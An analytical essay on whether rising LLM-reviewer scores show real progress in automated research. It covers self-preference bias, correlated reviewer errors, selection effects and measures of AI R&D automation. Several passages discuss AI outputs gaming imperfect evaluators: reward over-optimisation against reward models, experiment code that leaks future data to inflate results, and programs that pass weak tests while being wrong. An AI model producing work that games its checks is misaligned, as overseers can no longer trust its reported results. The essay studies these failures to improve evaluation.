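Self-preference is a model's tendency to score its own text, or that of related models, higher than the quality warrants. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that LLM evaluators recognise and favour their own output. In the rewriting experiment, GPT models did all the rewriting, and the GPT reviewers tended to raise their scores more than the Claude reviewer did. Baumann and colleagues consider this consistent with self-preference. But because no papers were rewritten by Claude, it's also possible that the GPT reviewers respond more strongly to any rewriting.

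A model may give its own papers the highest scores because they are the best in the test, not because it is biased. Distinguishing bias from deserved scores requires comparing the scores different reviewers give to the same papers, or to papers of equal quality.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, attempted this with real conference reviews. They estimated from word frequencies which papers and reviews at ICLR 2024 and 2025 contained a substantial amount of LLM-written text. The average ratings were:

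| | Human review | LLM-assisted review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper with little or no LLM text | 5.12 | 5.37 | 0.25 |
| LLM-assisted paper | 4.15 | 4.78 | 0.63 |

LLM-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews to both LLM-assisted papers and other papers, but the increase was 0.38 points larger for LLM-assisted papers. Subtracting one increase from the other removes the effect of any general leniency in LLM-assisted reviews and any overall gap in quality between the two kinds of paper. The difference was still 0.376 points after the researchers adjusted for each paper's research area.

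This calculation wrongly assumes that LLM-assisted reviews are equally lenient to weak and strong papers. They scored weak papers 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did, but scored strong papers about the same. LLM-assisted papers were also more common among weak papers, making up 6.2% of the lowest-quality group and 2.2% of the highest.

Sharma and colleagues therefore compared the two kinds of review on 10,945 papers that had received both. The extra leniency towards LLM-assisted papers fell to 0.096 points (p = 0.058). They conclude that most of the apparent favouritism was leniency towards weak papers in general. A small amount of real favouritism remains possible. In another analysis, they found extra leniency of about half a point for papers of middling quality, but comparing reviews of the same paper didn't confirm it.

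These reviews came from people who used LLMs to some extent, so the researchers also had GPT-4o review papers by itself. Relative to human reviewers, GPT-4o favored LLM-assisted papers over others by 0.63 points when the sample included rejected papers. Among accepted papers, the difference nearly disappeared at all three conferences tested. GPT-4o gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, whatever its quality, so the papers that human reviewers rated lowest appeared to gain the most.

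In the simple model, a reviewer like that has an $a$ close to zero. It would miss most real progress, so flat scores wouldn't show that research had stopped improving. If its scores rose, presentation or kinship would be a more likely explanation than with a reviewer that responds strongly to quality.

None of this directly measures how much a model overrates papers by its own family. Sharma and colleagues didn't know which model had helped with each paper or review, so their results are about LLMs in general. This bias could still affect the results in The AI Scientist. Its Automated Reviewer runs on o4-mini, which OpenAI released on the same day as o3, one of the newest author models in the release-date plot. If o4-mini favours text by similar models, o3 would probably benefit more than GPT-4, and the trend would look steeper than it should.

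### Why agreement between LLM reviewers is weak evidence

Using reviewers from several companies reduces the effect of self-preference, since one reviewer's bias towards its own model family wouldn't affect the others' scores. The reviewers may still share errors, such as overrating the same kind of prose, because different LLMs learn from similar data.

The design effect applies here too, because correlated errors reduce the benefit of averaging. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of 0.5, three reviewers are worth only 1.5 independent ones, and adding more can never make them worth more than 2.

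Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of 0.49 between the scores of different LLM reviewers, 0.15 between LLM and human scores, and about 0.14 between the scores of different human reviewers. Correcting the LLM-human correlation for the noise in human scores gives an estimated correlation of 0.15 / √0.14 = 0.40 with a very large human panel.

If LLM reviewers agreed with each other only because they all tracked the panel's opinion, the correlation between two of them would be about 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16. The observed figure is three times as high. If the 0.15 is a correlation with the average of several human reviews, the expected figure is lower still. The numbers are rough because the experiment used only 60 papers, but they suggest that most of the agreement between LLM reviewers comes from something they don't share with people. We can't tell from the agreement alone whether that is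 a real strength that people overlook or a shared bias.

The LLM reviews of a paper were also more alike in their text than the human reviews, with an average similarity of 0.88 compared with 0.81, on a measure where identical texts score 1. The models also repeated questions across papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in the Claude reviewer's comments on 22% of the papers, while no phrase appeared in the human reviews of more than 1%.

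*Prompt-to-Paper* (Kamran, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) relies on this kind of agreement to validate a system that writes bioinformatics papers. The system's own automatic scorer gave its five test papers an average of 64 out of 100, and three LLM reviewers then gave them an average of 7.4 out of 10. Kamran and colleagues call this "cross-validation" and take it to show that the automatic scores are about right "even without direct human calibration". One human reviewer also scored the papers.

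| Paper | Claude | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 | Human | Automatic scorer (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution matrices | 7.3 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 8 | 68.6 |
| TP53 mutations | 7.3 | 8.9 | 6.5 | 8 | 63.2 |
| CpG islands | 6.1 | 8.1 | 5.5 | 7 | 63.2 |
| Codon adaptation | 6.3 | 8.3 | 6.5 | 6 | 62.0 |
| Codon usage | 7.6 | 8.6 | 7.5 | 6 | 60.9 |

Kamran and colleagues report that the LLMs, the human reviewer and the automatic scorer all converged on the same ranking, but the scores don't support this. The LLMs gave the codon usage paper their highest average score, 7.9, while the human reviewer ranked it joint last and the automatic scorer ranked it last. Pairs of LLM reviewers correlate at 0.68 to 0.87, but the LLMs' average scores correlate at only 0.22 with the human scores. Five papers and one human reviewer are too few to estimate these correlations well or to show that the scores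 are valid, and the LLMs' agreement with each other doesn't make up for that.

The reviewers ranked the papers similarly but disagreed about errors. Claude and DeepSeek R1 found specific mistakes in four of the five papers, including a result of 21 for a quantity that can't exceed 20. Both gave the papers an average of 6.1 for technical correctness, while GPT-4o gave them 8.6. The human reviewer wrote that two of the papers had fake references, although the system's own check had found no invalid citations.

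DeepSeek models wrote all five papers, so DeepSeek R1 was reviewing papers by models from its own family. It gave the lowest average score of the three reviewers, but this doesn't rule out self-preference, because R1 could be a harsh reviewer that was less harsh than usual here. Testing this would require its scores for papers by other models. Kamran and colleagues acknowledge that each LLM reviewer has its own biases and that their scorer still needs calibration against human judgements.

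*AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that revises papers in response to AI reviews. The paper checks the AI reviewer's scores against human ratings before using them to judge revisions. The correlation was 0.57 with one underlying model and 0.48 with another. Comparing the reviewer with humans is a better starting point than measuring agreement among LLMs, but the check used conference submissions, so it doesn't show whether the reviewer overrates the system's own writing.

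## What can a rise in scores across model releases establish?

Even with an unbiased LLM reviewer, a rise in scores could show only that newer author models produce better papers, not why. Developers change many things between releases, and any of those changes could have raised the scores. Knowing which one did would help predict whether the gain will carry over to other research topics. A gain from better coding should carry over, but a gain from having read many papers on one topic might not.

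### What changes along with the date

| What changes | How it could raise a score | Is it better research? |
|---|---|---|
| Size and training compute | The model knows more and reasons better | Yes, if the experiments or arguments improve |
| Training data | The model knows recent methods and datasets | Yes, if it chooses better questions and comparisons |
| Post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions, among other things | The model fills in the paper template correctly and writes confident prose | Only partly |
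| Coding skill | More experiments run, with fewer bugs | Yes |
| Context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once | The paper matches the code and results more closely | Yes |
| Default reasoning length | The model checks its plans and corrects mistakes | Yes, but the gain comes from inference compute |
| Exposure to published papers and reviews | The model learns what reviewers praise, or repeats a published idea | No, unless it uses the papers to do something new |

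Several of these changed a lot between 2023 and 2025. The version of GPT-4 in the release-date plot can take in about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), too few for a long paper and its code. Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 2024, can take in at least a million. Unlike GPT-4, o1 and o3 reason at length before they answer. The AI Scientist's settings also vary with the model. Yamada and colleagues list an output limit of 8,192 tokens for code written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20,000 for Claude Sonnet 4, so the newer model could write a longer program in a single response.

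These features still arrive together in 2026. According to *Mythos Begets Fable, Cursor's Composer 2.5, Agents Building Agents*, Claude Fable 5 accepts up to a million tokens and its reasoning is always on, with five levels of effort. Anthropic reports that the model's successor, Fable 5.1, scored 52.6% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks, compared with 24.7% for Fable 5. But R&D World notes that the gains required more tokens, so some of the improvement may be due to inference compute.

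Exposure to published work is harder to judge. ICLR makes its reviews public, so later models may have trained on more of them. A 2025 model has probably also trained on more papers about Waterbirds and CelebA, the datasets in the template-free runs, than a 2023 model has. That could help it design a better experiment, but it could also lead it to present a published method as its own. The Automated Reviewer doesn't search the literature, so it might credit that method as original.

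### Release date doesn't reveal a model's size

Yamada and colleagues write that their results indicate that "model scale" is important to the quality of the papers. Scale usually means the number of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or the amount of training compute. The release-date plot shows neither, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't published the sizes of the 11 models that wrote the papers.

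Newer models aren't always larger. Gemini 2.0 Flash came out after Gemini 1.5 Pro but belongs to Google's smaller, faster line. OpenAI charged much less for GPT-4o than for GPT-4, which suggests a smaller model, although more efficient hardware or a lower profit margin could also explain the price.

The larger test of the template-based mode included two models of known size. Llama-3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, while DeepSeek Coder has 236 billion and uses only 21 billion of them for each token. The smaller model scored at least 1.3 points higher on all three templates. This is the study's only comparison using published sizes, and it goes against the claim about scale, although two models can't show that size is unimportant.

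### Why a regression can't separate the causes

Researchers often try to separate causes with a regression, which estimates the effect of each variable while holding the others constant. Suppose someone had reliable figures for training compute and wanted to separate its effect from that of release date. (They would use the logarithm of compute, because it grows by multiples.) If the two variables have a correlation of $r$, the variance of each estimated effect grows by the variance inflation factor:

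$$\text{VIF} = \frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

With $r$ = 0.9, the variance inflation factor is 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.3. Most late models also used a lot of compute, so only the few exceptions help separate the two effects.

The correlation between date and compute multiplies the variance by 5.3, and so multiplies standard errors by about 2.3. Suppose the estimated effect is half a point, and its standard error would be 0.2 if date and compute were unrelated. The estimate would then be 2.5 standard errors from zero, which most researchers would accept as a real effect. With the correlation, the standard error is 0.46, and the same estimate is only 1.1 standard errors from zero. Getting the standard error back down to 0.2 would take 5.3 times as many models, or about 58 instead of 11.

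The combined effect is much easier to estimate. If both variables are on a standardised scale, the variance of the estimate is proportional to 2 / (1 + $r$) for the sum of their effects and 2 / (1 − $r$) for the difference. With $r$ = 0.9, these are about 1 and 20. The same data could therefore show clearly that scores rise when date and compute rise together, but provide almost no information about how much each contributes.

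The problem gets worse with more variables. The table above lists eight, counting size and training compute separately. Estimating eight effects and a starting level from 11 models would leave only two more observations than values to estimate.

The models also aren't independent, because a developer reuses data, methods and staff from one model to the next. If OpenAI changed its post-training in early 2024 in a way that raised scores, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 could all have scored higher as a result, and one change would look like three separate pieces of evidence for a trend. Looking at each company's models separately would help a little, because a trend at all three companies is less likely to come from one company's choices, but each series would be very short.

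Outsiders can't do much better without data from inside the companies. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, analysed Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR could "confidently" rule out growth in training compute as the reason. METR's researchers guessed that AI's own help with the research explained much of the acceleration, but much of their evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so other researchers can't check it.

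### How The AI Scientist's fixed parts affect the slope

If Yamada and colleagues changed only the coding model in the template-free runs, then GPT-4, a 2023 model, implemented ideas from o3, a 2025 model that also criticised its code. That help probably raised the scores of the older models' papers. A system built entirely from 2023 models would have scored lower, so the plot would understate how much complete systems had improved.

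The number of experiments may also have differed between models. Yamada and colleagues give the budget for each of the first two stages as "16 or 20 nodes" without saying which models got which. If the newer models got 20, they had 72 nodes in total and the older ones had 64. That difference would probably have had a small effect on scores. In the compute plot, increasing the total from 44 to 72 nodes raised scores by at most 0.8 points, if the early stages used 40 nodes. At the same rate per doubling, going from 64 to 72 would add at most about 0.2 points.

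OpenAI made both the reviewing model, o4-mini, and five of the author models. If o4-mini favoured all OpenAI models equally, the slope would probably be too shallow, because the only 2023 models on the list are OpenAI's and their higher scores would raise the early end of the line. The slope would be too steep only if the bias were narrower and favoured models like o3.

### What happens to failed runs

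Each point in the release-date plot averages a fixed number of finished papers. Yamada and colleagues don't say whether every run succeeded, whether they replaced failed runs, or whether they chose ideas that every model could finish. Their larger test shows how much this can matter. On the diffusion template, each model started with 51 ideas. The last column of the table gives every idea that didn't become a paper a score of 1, the lowest on the NeurIPS scale.

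| Author model | Finished papers | Mean score of finished papers | Mean score with failures as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37 | 2.97 | 2.43 |
| GPT-4o | 16 | 2.81 | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 28 | 2.61 | 1.88 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 20 | 1.30 | 1.12 |

For GPT-4o, the calculation is (16 × 2.81 + 35 × 1) / 51 = 1.57. Including failures increases the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.16 to 0.86. If these had been two releases a year apart, including failures would have made the slope more than five times as steep.

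Including failures can reverse a trend across model releases. DeepSeek Coder came out about a month after GPT-4o, and its finished papers scored 0.20 lower than GPT-4o's. With failures included, DeepSeek Coder scores 0.32 higher.

Failures should be left out when measuring how good the finished papers are, but included when estimating what to expect from one run of the system. The penalty of 1 is arbitrary and probably too harsh. The system discards ideas that are too similar to earlier work, so some of the missing papers may never have been started. GPT-4o also often failed because of LaTeX errors, which have little to do with research ability.

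Leaving out failures probably makes the release-date trend look too shallow, especially if an older model's finished papers come from the easier ideas.

### Why the trend can't simply continue past mid-2025

Suppose average scores rose steadily from 2 in mid-2023 to 4 in mid-2025. With $t$ as the number of years since mid-2024, both of these curves fit:

$$S_{\text{line}} = 3 + t, \qquad S_{\text{curve}} = 1 + \frac{4}{1+e^{-1.1t}}$$

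The second is an S-curve that levels off at 5. Over those two years, the curves never differ by more than 0.04 points, far too little to detect with a few papers per model. But by mid-2027, the line reaches 6, a weak accept at NeurIPS, while the S-curve reaches only 4.9.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes a scenario for AI progress in general in which exponential trends turn out to be S-curves. Anthropic considers this unlikely because no flattening is visible so far. For a trend like the one in this example, the lack of visible flattening is only weak evidence against an S-curve, because the middle of an S-curve is almost straight.

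The causes of a trend can change as well. If scores rose until 2025 mainly because models stopped writing code that crashed, the gains would slow once almost all the code ran. Further gains would have to come from something else, such as better ideas, which might improve at a different rate. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example from older benchmarks. In 2013, someone could have used the trend in speech recognition to estimate scores for 2015, but not to predict that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

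Yamada and colleagues also give reasons to extrapolate that don't depend on their plot. They cite METR's earlier finding that the length of tasks AI can complete reliably doubles every seven months, and they point out that machine learning methods often improve quickly once they begin to work. Sakana AI goes further, writing that a new capability becomes "superhuman surprisingly soon". But Yamada and colleagues name weaknesses that have proved hard to fix, such as confidently wrong answers.

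An extrapolated forecast can also be too low. METR found that Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as in the previous two years, so a straight line drawn in 2025 would have underestimated that progress. Yet this acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Research papers also involve less well-defined work, such as choosing a question worth asking. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence isn't enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research.

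### Should the reviewer stay the same?

Using one frozen reviewer, as Yamada and colleagues did with o4-mini, keeps the reviewer's general leniency constant. But that reviewer may not be capable enough to judge papers by newer author models. Suppose a reviewer starts every paper at 5 and takes off half a point for each serious error it finds. The old author model's papers contain four errors each, and the new model's contain two. An old reviewer that finds half of the errors scores the papers 4 and 4.5, a gain of half a point. A new reviewer that finds them all scores the papers 3 and 4, a gain of one point.

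| | Old papers | New papers | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old reviewer | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| New reviewer | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

Keeping the old reviewer shows only half of the gain, and upgrading the reviewer along with the author model would hide all of it. The old reviewer gives the old papers 4.0 and the new reviewer gives the new papers 4.0, so the study would find no progress although the number of errors had halved. If the new reviewer were more lenient, the study would overstate the gain.

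A frozen reviewer can also overstate progress if the new model's errors are harder to spot. If the new papers had four errors, like the old ones, but the reviewer found only one, their score would still rise from 4.0 to 4.5.

When models outgrow an ordinary benchmark, it's usually obvious because their scores approach 100%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), models now take only months to saturate evaluations that were supposed to stay difficult for years. With an LLM reviewer there is no such sign, because it can keep giving papers 4s and 5s long after it has stopped finding their errors.

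Researchers can still compare models across releases after upgrading a measure if they rescore the older models on the new version. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares language models, changed its Intelligence Index in September 2026 by upgrading one test and adding another. It published scores on the new version for the latest models and for earlier ones such as Claude Fable 5, which got 50, three points below the leaders. These scores are comparable because they all come from the same version.

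Even with consistent scoring, how fast scores rise depends on what the measure rewards. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* compares Anthropic's index of AI capability with one from the research organisation Epoch AI. The two differ on recent progress, and Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and multi-step tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on Epoch's. Two LLM reviewers could differ in the same way if one gave more weight to sound experiments and the other to originality.

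### A second trend rated by models

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports another trend that depends on a language model's judgement. It introduces the R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of the company's AI research and development its model Claude performs. The scale, developed by Epoch AI and explained in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says that AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

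Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. In August, it led or collaborated on more than 90%, and none of the work had reached AL5. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work from internal records such as Slack messages.

The index measures who does the work, so it can rise without the research getting better. It also depends on a single boundary, between AL3 and AL4. Suppose that in August Claude actually led 18% of the work and collaborated on 72%. If the rating model misclassified one in nine collaborative tasks as led by Claude, the index would be 26%, which is 8 points too high.

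The same error rate in both months couldn't explain the whole rise, though. If one in nine collaborative tasks had also been counted as led in February, a total below 1% would mean that Claude was collaborating on less than 9% of the work. That seems too low for a company whose engineers were already writing code with Claude. The distortion could be larger only if the error rate had grown, for example because employees began to describe their work differently or because AI agents wrote more of the records. That would again be differential bias, but between months rather than between author models.

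Here too, a change between two dates can't be attributed to the models alone. Anthropic released new models between February and August, but its employees may also have become better at delegating or more willing to do it, and the kinds of work may have changed.

Anthropic acknowledges some of these problems. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* mentions the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor the index. METR's assessment was separate from that plan and measured the speed of progress, so it doesn't confirm the 26%. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it's hard to know exactly how much. The share of work that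 AI leads therefore can't simply be converted into a rate of progress.

### The strongest claim the release-date trend supports

Yamada and colleagues replaced the author model in their own system and kept the reviewer and research topics the same, so each comparison is close to an experiment. The trend therefore supports the causal claim that, on the topics tested, replacing an early author model with one released a year or two later usually raised the Automated Reviewer's score. It doesn't show which differences between the models caused the increase, or that every later model would do better.

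Some of the rise also plausibly reflects better research. Better prose probably can't explain all of it, since rewriting added only 0.45 points on average in Baumann and colleagues' experiment. The scores are also in the low range, where human reviewers agree with each other most. CORE-Bench, which has known answers, shows rapid progress on a related skill.

Yamada and colleagues' reading of the template-based papers offers a little more support. They judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet's papers the best and GPT-4o's second best, and they say the Automated Reviewer's scores confirm this. The scores put Claude first on all three templates, but DeepSeek Coder scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on two.

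The most likely improvement is that newer models run more competent experiments. If o3 supplied the ideas for every model, the template-free results can't show whether newer models also have better ideas.

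## What can a rise in scores with more inference compute establish?

The compute trend is easier to interpret than the release-date trend because researchers can choose how much inference compute a system gets, but not when a company releases a model. When Yamada and colleagues raised the node budget from 4 to 32, they kept the same author model (Claude Sonnet 4), research ideas and early code, so differences in training data or model size can't explain the higher scores. Either the larger budget caused the rise or it was due to chance, which is possible with only three ideas.

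It's less clear how the larger budget raised the scores. Extra nodes allow new experiments, but also debugging, better plots and more results to choose from. Some of these improve the research, but others may improve only the score.

### What extra nodes pay for

In the release-date runs, the search used part of its compute budget on repairs, choosing a buggy node to fix with a probability of 0.2 and otherwise extending a working one. If 30% of attempts fail, two attempts both fail 9% of the time, and four all fail less than 1% of the time. At the smallest budgets, a few extra nodes could therefore raise the average score just by making it more likely that the paper has a working experiment to report. That is a real improvement, but the gains stop once almost every run has a working experiment.

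Other nodes strengthen the evidence by repeating an experiment with different random seeds, so the paper can report an average and a spread. Another type of node only combines earlier results into figures.

The larger budgets also allow more ablation studies, with 16 ablation nodes instead of 2. Good ablation studies can make a paper sounder. But Ebadian and colleagues found that LLM judges sometimes mistake specific detail for soundness, so a reviewer might reward a long list of uninformative ablations.

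The system's own feedback affects what gets fixed. GPT-4o can mark a node as buggy just for a missing legend or an unclear label, so some of the extra compute goes into tidier figures. The prompt for finding the biggest problem with an experiment includes an instruction never to criticise a lack of statistical rigour, because the system will deal with that later.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

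With a larger budget, the LLM evaluator that picks the best node after each stage has more nodes to choose from. The selected node's score therefore tends to rise even if the extra compute doesn't make individual nodes better.

Suppose every attempt comes from the same normal distribution, and the evaluator's scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected score of the winner is 1.03 with 4 attempts and 2.07 with 32. How much of that is quality depends on how accurate the evaluator is. Let each score be the sum of quality and an independent error, $S = Q + E$, and let $h$ be the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality. If both parts are normally distributed, the expected quality of an attempt with score $S$ is

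$$E[Q \mid S] = h\,S$$

The table uses $h$ = 0.3.

| Attempts | Winner's expected score | Part that is quality | Part that is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 1.24 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.62 | 1.45 |

(The parts don't always add up exactly because of rounding.)

The evaluator's errors average zero across all attempts, but the winner's error is positive on average because the evaluator is more likely to choose an attempt it overrated. Because of this selected error, going from 4 attempts to 32 raises the winner's score by 1.04 but its quality by only 0.31, so the scores overstate the improvement more than threefold.

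An accuracy of $h$ = 0.3 is plausible for an LLM evaluator. An evaluator with that accuracy would pick the better of two random attempts about 68% of the time, close to Opus 4.6's 66% in Ebadian and colleagues' side-by-side comparisons. Those pairs were deliberately difficult, and the strongest models did better, but The AI Scientist guides its search with GPT-4o, which is much older than any of them.

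Selection improves the research in this example, but with diminishing returns. Going from 4 to 8 attempts adds 0.39 to the best attempt's expected score, while going from 16 to 32 adds 0.30. The best of 1,000 attempts would have an expected score of only 3.24.

The AI Scientist's search differs from this example in two ways. In the compute test, the evaluator chose among only 2 to 16 main-stage nodes, because the rest of each budget was used for ablations. The nodes weren't independent attempts either, since later ones build on earlier ones and may be better as a result. To separate the effect of selection from the effect of building on earlier nodes, researchers could also write up a randomly chosen working node at each budget. If the scores of those papers rose just as much, selection wouldn't explain the rise.

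### When a different model gives the final score

GPT-4o guides the search, but o4-mini reviews the finished paper. Using a different model for the final score removes some of the selected error, because the new reviewer may not overrate the same things. How much it removes depends on the correlation between the two models' errors, $\rho$. If the reviewer is as accurate as the evaluator, the final score it gives the winner is on average

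$$\bigl(h + (1-h)\,\rho\bigr) \times S_{\text{winner}}$$

Again with $h$ = 0.3, this gives:

| Correlation between the models' errors | Final score, best of 4 | Final score, best of 32 | Rise in score | Rise in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 1.35 | 0.68 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1.03 | 2.07 | 1.04 | 0.31 |

The final scores rise by exactly as much as quality does if the two models' errors are unrelated, but using a second model makes no difference if their errors are identical.

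Yamada and colleagues don't report how often GPT-4o and o4-mini make the same mistakes, but an experiment by Baumann and colleagues offers a rough guide. Different LLM reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49, and about 0.16 of that could come from tracking the opinion of a large human panel. If we use the panel's opinion as the measure of quality, the correlation between the reviewers' errors is (0.49 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16), or about 0.4. At that value, the final score would rise by about 0.60, nearly twice as much as quality. The correlation between errors may be lower in The AI Scientist, because GPT-4o judges code results and plots during the search while o4-mini reads the finished text.

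But two models can also make the same mistake without sharing a bias, if the evidence itself is misleading. When The AI Scientist worked on small language models, which predict the next character in a text, a common failure was code that leaked information about later characters and made the results look far better than they were. An evaluator that looks at performance will tend to pick a node with this leak, and a reviewer who sees only the paper will probably be impressed too. Replacing o4-mini with a model from another company wouldn't help much.

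### When more attempts make the result worse

In the example with normal errors, quality always rises with the number of attempts, but rare, serious faults can make it fall. Suppose 2% of attempts contain a leak, and the evaluator picks a leaking attempt whenever there is one and the best attempt otherwise. The chance of picking a leaking attempt is 8% with 4 attempts and 48% with 32. If a leaking attempt is worth −1 on the quality scale, the expected quality of the winner falls from 0.87 with 4 attempts to 0.61 with 32, while its apparent performance keeps rising.

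Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a similar decline in 2022 with reward models, which score a language model's answers and are usually trained on human preferences. Collecting enough human ratings would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then picked answers that the smaller models scored highly, or trained a language model to produce them. The smaller models' scores kept rising, but with enough optimisation the large model's scores levelled off and began to fall. Optimising a score so far that it stops tracking what it is supposed to measure is called reward over-optimisation.

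In a study of automated research, the LLM evaluator is like the small reward model, and careful human assessment is like the large one. The 2022 experiments went up to many thousands of attempts per question, so choosing among 16 nodes is much weaker selection. A decline within the range that Yamada and colleagues tested is possible but seems unlikely to come from over-optimisation alone. A decline is a much bigger concern for forecasts that extend the trend to thousands of nodes.

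Later work found limits with far fewer attempts, at least in programming. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) studied systems that keep generating programs until one passes a verifier, a check that accepts or rejects each attempt. They used the ordinary tests from two programming benchmarks as the verifier, then ran much more extensive tests on the accepted programs. One accepted program should have returned the positive numbers in a list, but it also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed the ordinary tests because they contained only whole numbers.

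More attempts can't fix this problem. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts are correct, 10% are wrong but pass the tests, and 70% fail. The first program to pass is correct with probability

$$\frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.10} = 0.67$$

About 67% of the programs that pass are correct, however many attempts the system makes. With ten attempts, the system finds a passing program 97% of the time, but its program is correct only 65% of the time. With unlimited attempts, the pass rate approaches 100% and the true accuracy approaches 67%. A stronger model that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt would still do better.

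Stroebl and colleagues generated at least 200 programs per task with each model on one benchmark and 50 on the other. Weaker models were more likely to produce wrong programs that passed the tests. As a result, several of them couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited inference compute.

They also calculated that if accepting a wrong program does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best number of attempts is five or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if computation is free. Models usually solve easy tasks within the first few attempts. The remaining tasks are harder, so a program that passes after many attempts is more likely to be wrong. For some models, however, the share of wrong programs rose slowly, and many more attempts were worthwhile when a wrong program did little harm.

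Stroebl and colleagues point out that they would have missed these gaps if their final check had used the same tests as the verifier instead of stricter ones. A study that selects papers with an LLM reviewer and then reports that reviewer's scores would miss such gaps too.

The comparison with research papers is inexact because The AI Scientist ranks its nodes and takes the best, while a verifier accepts or rejects attempts one at a time. Stroebl and colleagues tested only programming, but they argue that the same ceiling applies wherever a verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers, and they count LLM judges among imperfect verifiers. A formal proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so a rise in the number of theorems proved with more compute is much easier to trust than a rise in review scores.

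### A rating from the system's own tournament

Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in 2025, shows the same kind of trend for ideas instead of papers. A researcher gives the system a goal, and several agents built on Gemini 2.0 propose hypotheses, criticise them and develop the best ones. The system compares hypotheses in pairs and calculates Elo ratings from the results. According to Google DeepMind (2026), the newer Co-Scientist still ranks hypotheses with an Elo tournament and brings in fresh knowledge to widen the search.

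The ratings rose as the system used more compute, with no sign of levelling off. On a set of goals written by experts, its hypotheses also came to outrank answers from other models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. But the system rates its own hypotheses and uses the ratings to decide which ones to develop. If its judges overrate hypotheses that describe a detailed mechanism, the system will produce more of them and the ratings will rise.

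In the first of two checks on the ratings, Google's researchers had the system answer questions from GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Answers with higher Elo ratings were more likely to be correct. This is good evidence that the ratings are informative, and The AI Scientist's compute test has no comparable check. However, a correct answer to an exam question is different from a new hypothesis worth testing. An overall relationship between rating and accuracy also doesn't show that the ratings remain accurate among the top hypotheses, where the error introduced by selecting for high ratings is largest.

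In the second check, experts rated outputs for 11 research goals. They generally preferred the co-scientist's outputs to other models' and rated them higher for novelty and impact. This supports the claim that the system is better than those models, but it is weak evidence about the compute trend because the experts compared different systems. To test the trend, they would have to compare hypotheses from early and late in the same run without knowing which were which.

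### The same effort setting can mean different amounts of compute

Inference compute also complicates comparisons between model generations, because a setting such as "high effort" doesn't fix the number of tokens. Suppose an older author model uses 2 million tokens per paper on that setting and a newer one uses 6 million. If tripling the tokens helped as much as tripling the nodes could have in The AI Scientist, it could raise the score by up to 0.4 points. Most of a half-point lead for the newer model could then come from using more tokens.

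The amount of compute per node also varies. One node might run a five-minute script and another an experiment that takes the full hour. Two author models with 32 nodes each can therefore use very different amounts of compute, especially if one tends to write more ambitious experiments.

Costs can differ even more than token counts. Yamada and colleagues give approximate costs for their larger test of the template-based mode. The table gives totals across the three templates.

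| Author model | Total cost | Finished papers | Cost per finished paper | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $750 | 81 | $9.26 | 3.08 |
| GPT-4o | $900 | 43 | $20.93 | 2.70 |
| DeepSeek Coder | $30 | 79 | $0.38 | 2.70 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | $360 | 66 | $5.45 | 1.18 |

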